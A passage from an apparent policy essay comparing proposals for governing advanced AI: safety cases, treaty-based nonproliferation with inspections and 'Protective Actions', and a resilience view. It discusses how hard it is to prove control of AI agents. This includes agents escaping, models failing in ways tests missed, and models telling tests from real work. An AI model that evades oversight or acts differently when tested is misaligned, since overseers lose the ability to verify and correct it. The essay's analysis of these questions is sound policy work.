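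| Safety cases | Partly, through security | Yes, but with weak evidence so far | Yes, and mainly this during training | None, unless outsiders must approve the case |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier" | No | If the evaluators test for it | If the evaluators test for it | Resident inspectors |
| Treaty-following AI | No | Yes | Only if the treaty forbids escape and the agent obeys | A treaty text, and checks on whether the agent follows it |

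### Whether anyone could prove control

A sceptic can object that no accepted test of control exists, so a demand for proof will become either a permanent ban or a formality. OpenAI's experience supports this. The company reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that, during limited internal use, a model built for very long tasks had failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous abilities cannot deal with unknown kinds of failure, whereas aviation has long records of how aircraft fail.

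An agent held to the one-in-a-million limit that American designers apply to warhead accidents would also need a great deal of testing. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that it commits a serious breach in fewer than one task in a million, a developer would need to run about three million tasks without a breach. A large company could run that many, but the tasks would have to resemble the agent's future work, and the agent would have to be unable to tell that they were tests. Weapons designers don't rely on millions of test crashes because they can calculate from physics how a stronglink behaves, which nobody can yet do for a model.

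OpenAI's reply is to proceed gradually. It paused access to the long-running model, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use. This works as long as the early failures are small. Scher and colleagues argue that ignorance is a reason to stop. They would prefer to limit systems by what they can do, but nobody can predict that before training, so they limit compute instead.

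The objection therefore weakens the argument for safety cases more than the argument for a ban. A safety case needs convincing evidence before each run, whereas governments could start a ban with only a count of chips. They would need a test of control only to lift the ban, and without one, the decision to lift it would be political. A government that wanted to build superintelligence might declare the evidence sufficient, while a rival that was behind might never accept it.

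### Inspectors in the laboratory, and the use of force

The draft agreement would also require closer inspection than past arms control treaties did. At Votkinsk the Americans mostly stayed at the factory gate. Under the draft, foreign officials would work in data centres, read training code and question scientists. If the leading members suspected a secret site, the host country would have to open it within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

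Scher and colleagues point to domestic precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat companies may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. Sensitive military sites could use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreigners. The nuclear and meat examples show that businesses can tolerate permanent inspection. But those inspectors are American officials in American plants, and giving a Chinese official a veto over a training run in California would be a different matter.

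The draft may not be intrusive enough in one respect. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft leaves the two governments to fill this gap with their own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues suggest building up in stages, starting with measures to create trust, as arms control has often done.

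Enforcement could start a war. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to air strikes on data centres. Force would be a last resort, normally used after sanctions. The attacker would have to state publicly what would make it stop, and could not seize territory or replace the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

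Countries outside the agreement would have made no commitments, however, and some of them might have nuclear weapons. The draft's military precedents are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute how early a state may act on it. A government that discovered an unauthorised run in its own territory would have to halt and report it, but others might take the report for a cover story.

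Scher and colleagues answer that states would use force anyway once they understood the danger, so clear rules deter better and leave less room for abuse. Their proposal improves on the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, since inspectors could establish some facts before anyone attacked. But it is safer than a world in which nobody threatens data centres only if the danger from superintelligence is about as great as Scher and colleagues believe.

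### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this whole approach starts from a mistaken picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because organisations have to redesign their work before they can use a new invention well. They think people can shape this process and remain in charge of it.

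They see control as something engineers build and keep improving, with tools such as limited permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs. This doesn't require proving once and for all that a model is safe, and they argue that no model can be safe by itself, because harm depends on how people use it. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing. The defence belongs with the email provider, which can filter out phishing whether or not AI wrote it.

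Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation would make society more fragile. Enforcement would become harder as models got cheaper, and would require surveillance on a scale that free societies should not accept. Nonproliferation would also leave a few companies in charge of AI, so that a single flaw could affect everyone, and would deny useful tools to defenders. They prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly. Governments could require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, strengthen defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, and hire people who understand the technology. Most of these measures would help even if the more alarming forecasts proved right.

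Horowitz and Kahn's AI Frontiers essay also argues for regulating AI by sector. Governments already regulate nearly everything people might use AI for, from bank loans to weapons testing, and can update those rules. If freely available models somewhat behind the best are good enough for most companies, criminals and armies, controls on the few leading systems will not restrict the uses that matter.

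Some events fit this view well. Microsoft's patch blocked NotPetya's stolen attack tool, Hugging Face noticed its own break-in, and a software maintainer rejected the British agent's malicious code. The Medicare intrusion fits less well, because the victim seems not to have noticed it.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may stay cheap while defence stays impractical. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a while. The two sides disagree about whether society would survive its first serious failures. Resilience lets society learn from failures it survives, but it would not help if a single failure killed everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals the most speculative of the risks, and they don't think governments should base drastic policies on it.

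Both sides could support incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and limits on what agents may do without permission. They disagree about open models. Narayanan and Kapoor want a hospital's security staff to have AI tools as good as an attacker's, and an open model is one way to provide them. Under the draft agreement, nobody could train a new open model with more than 10^24 FLOP, even for defense, unless the United States and China agreed to an exception.
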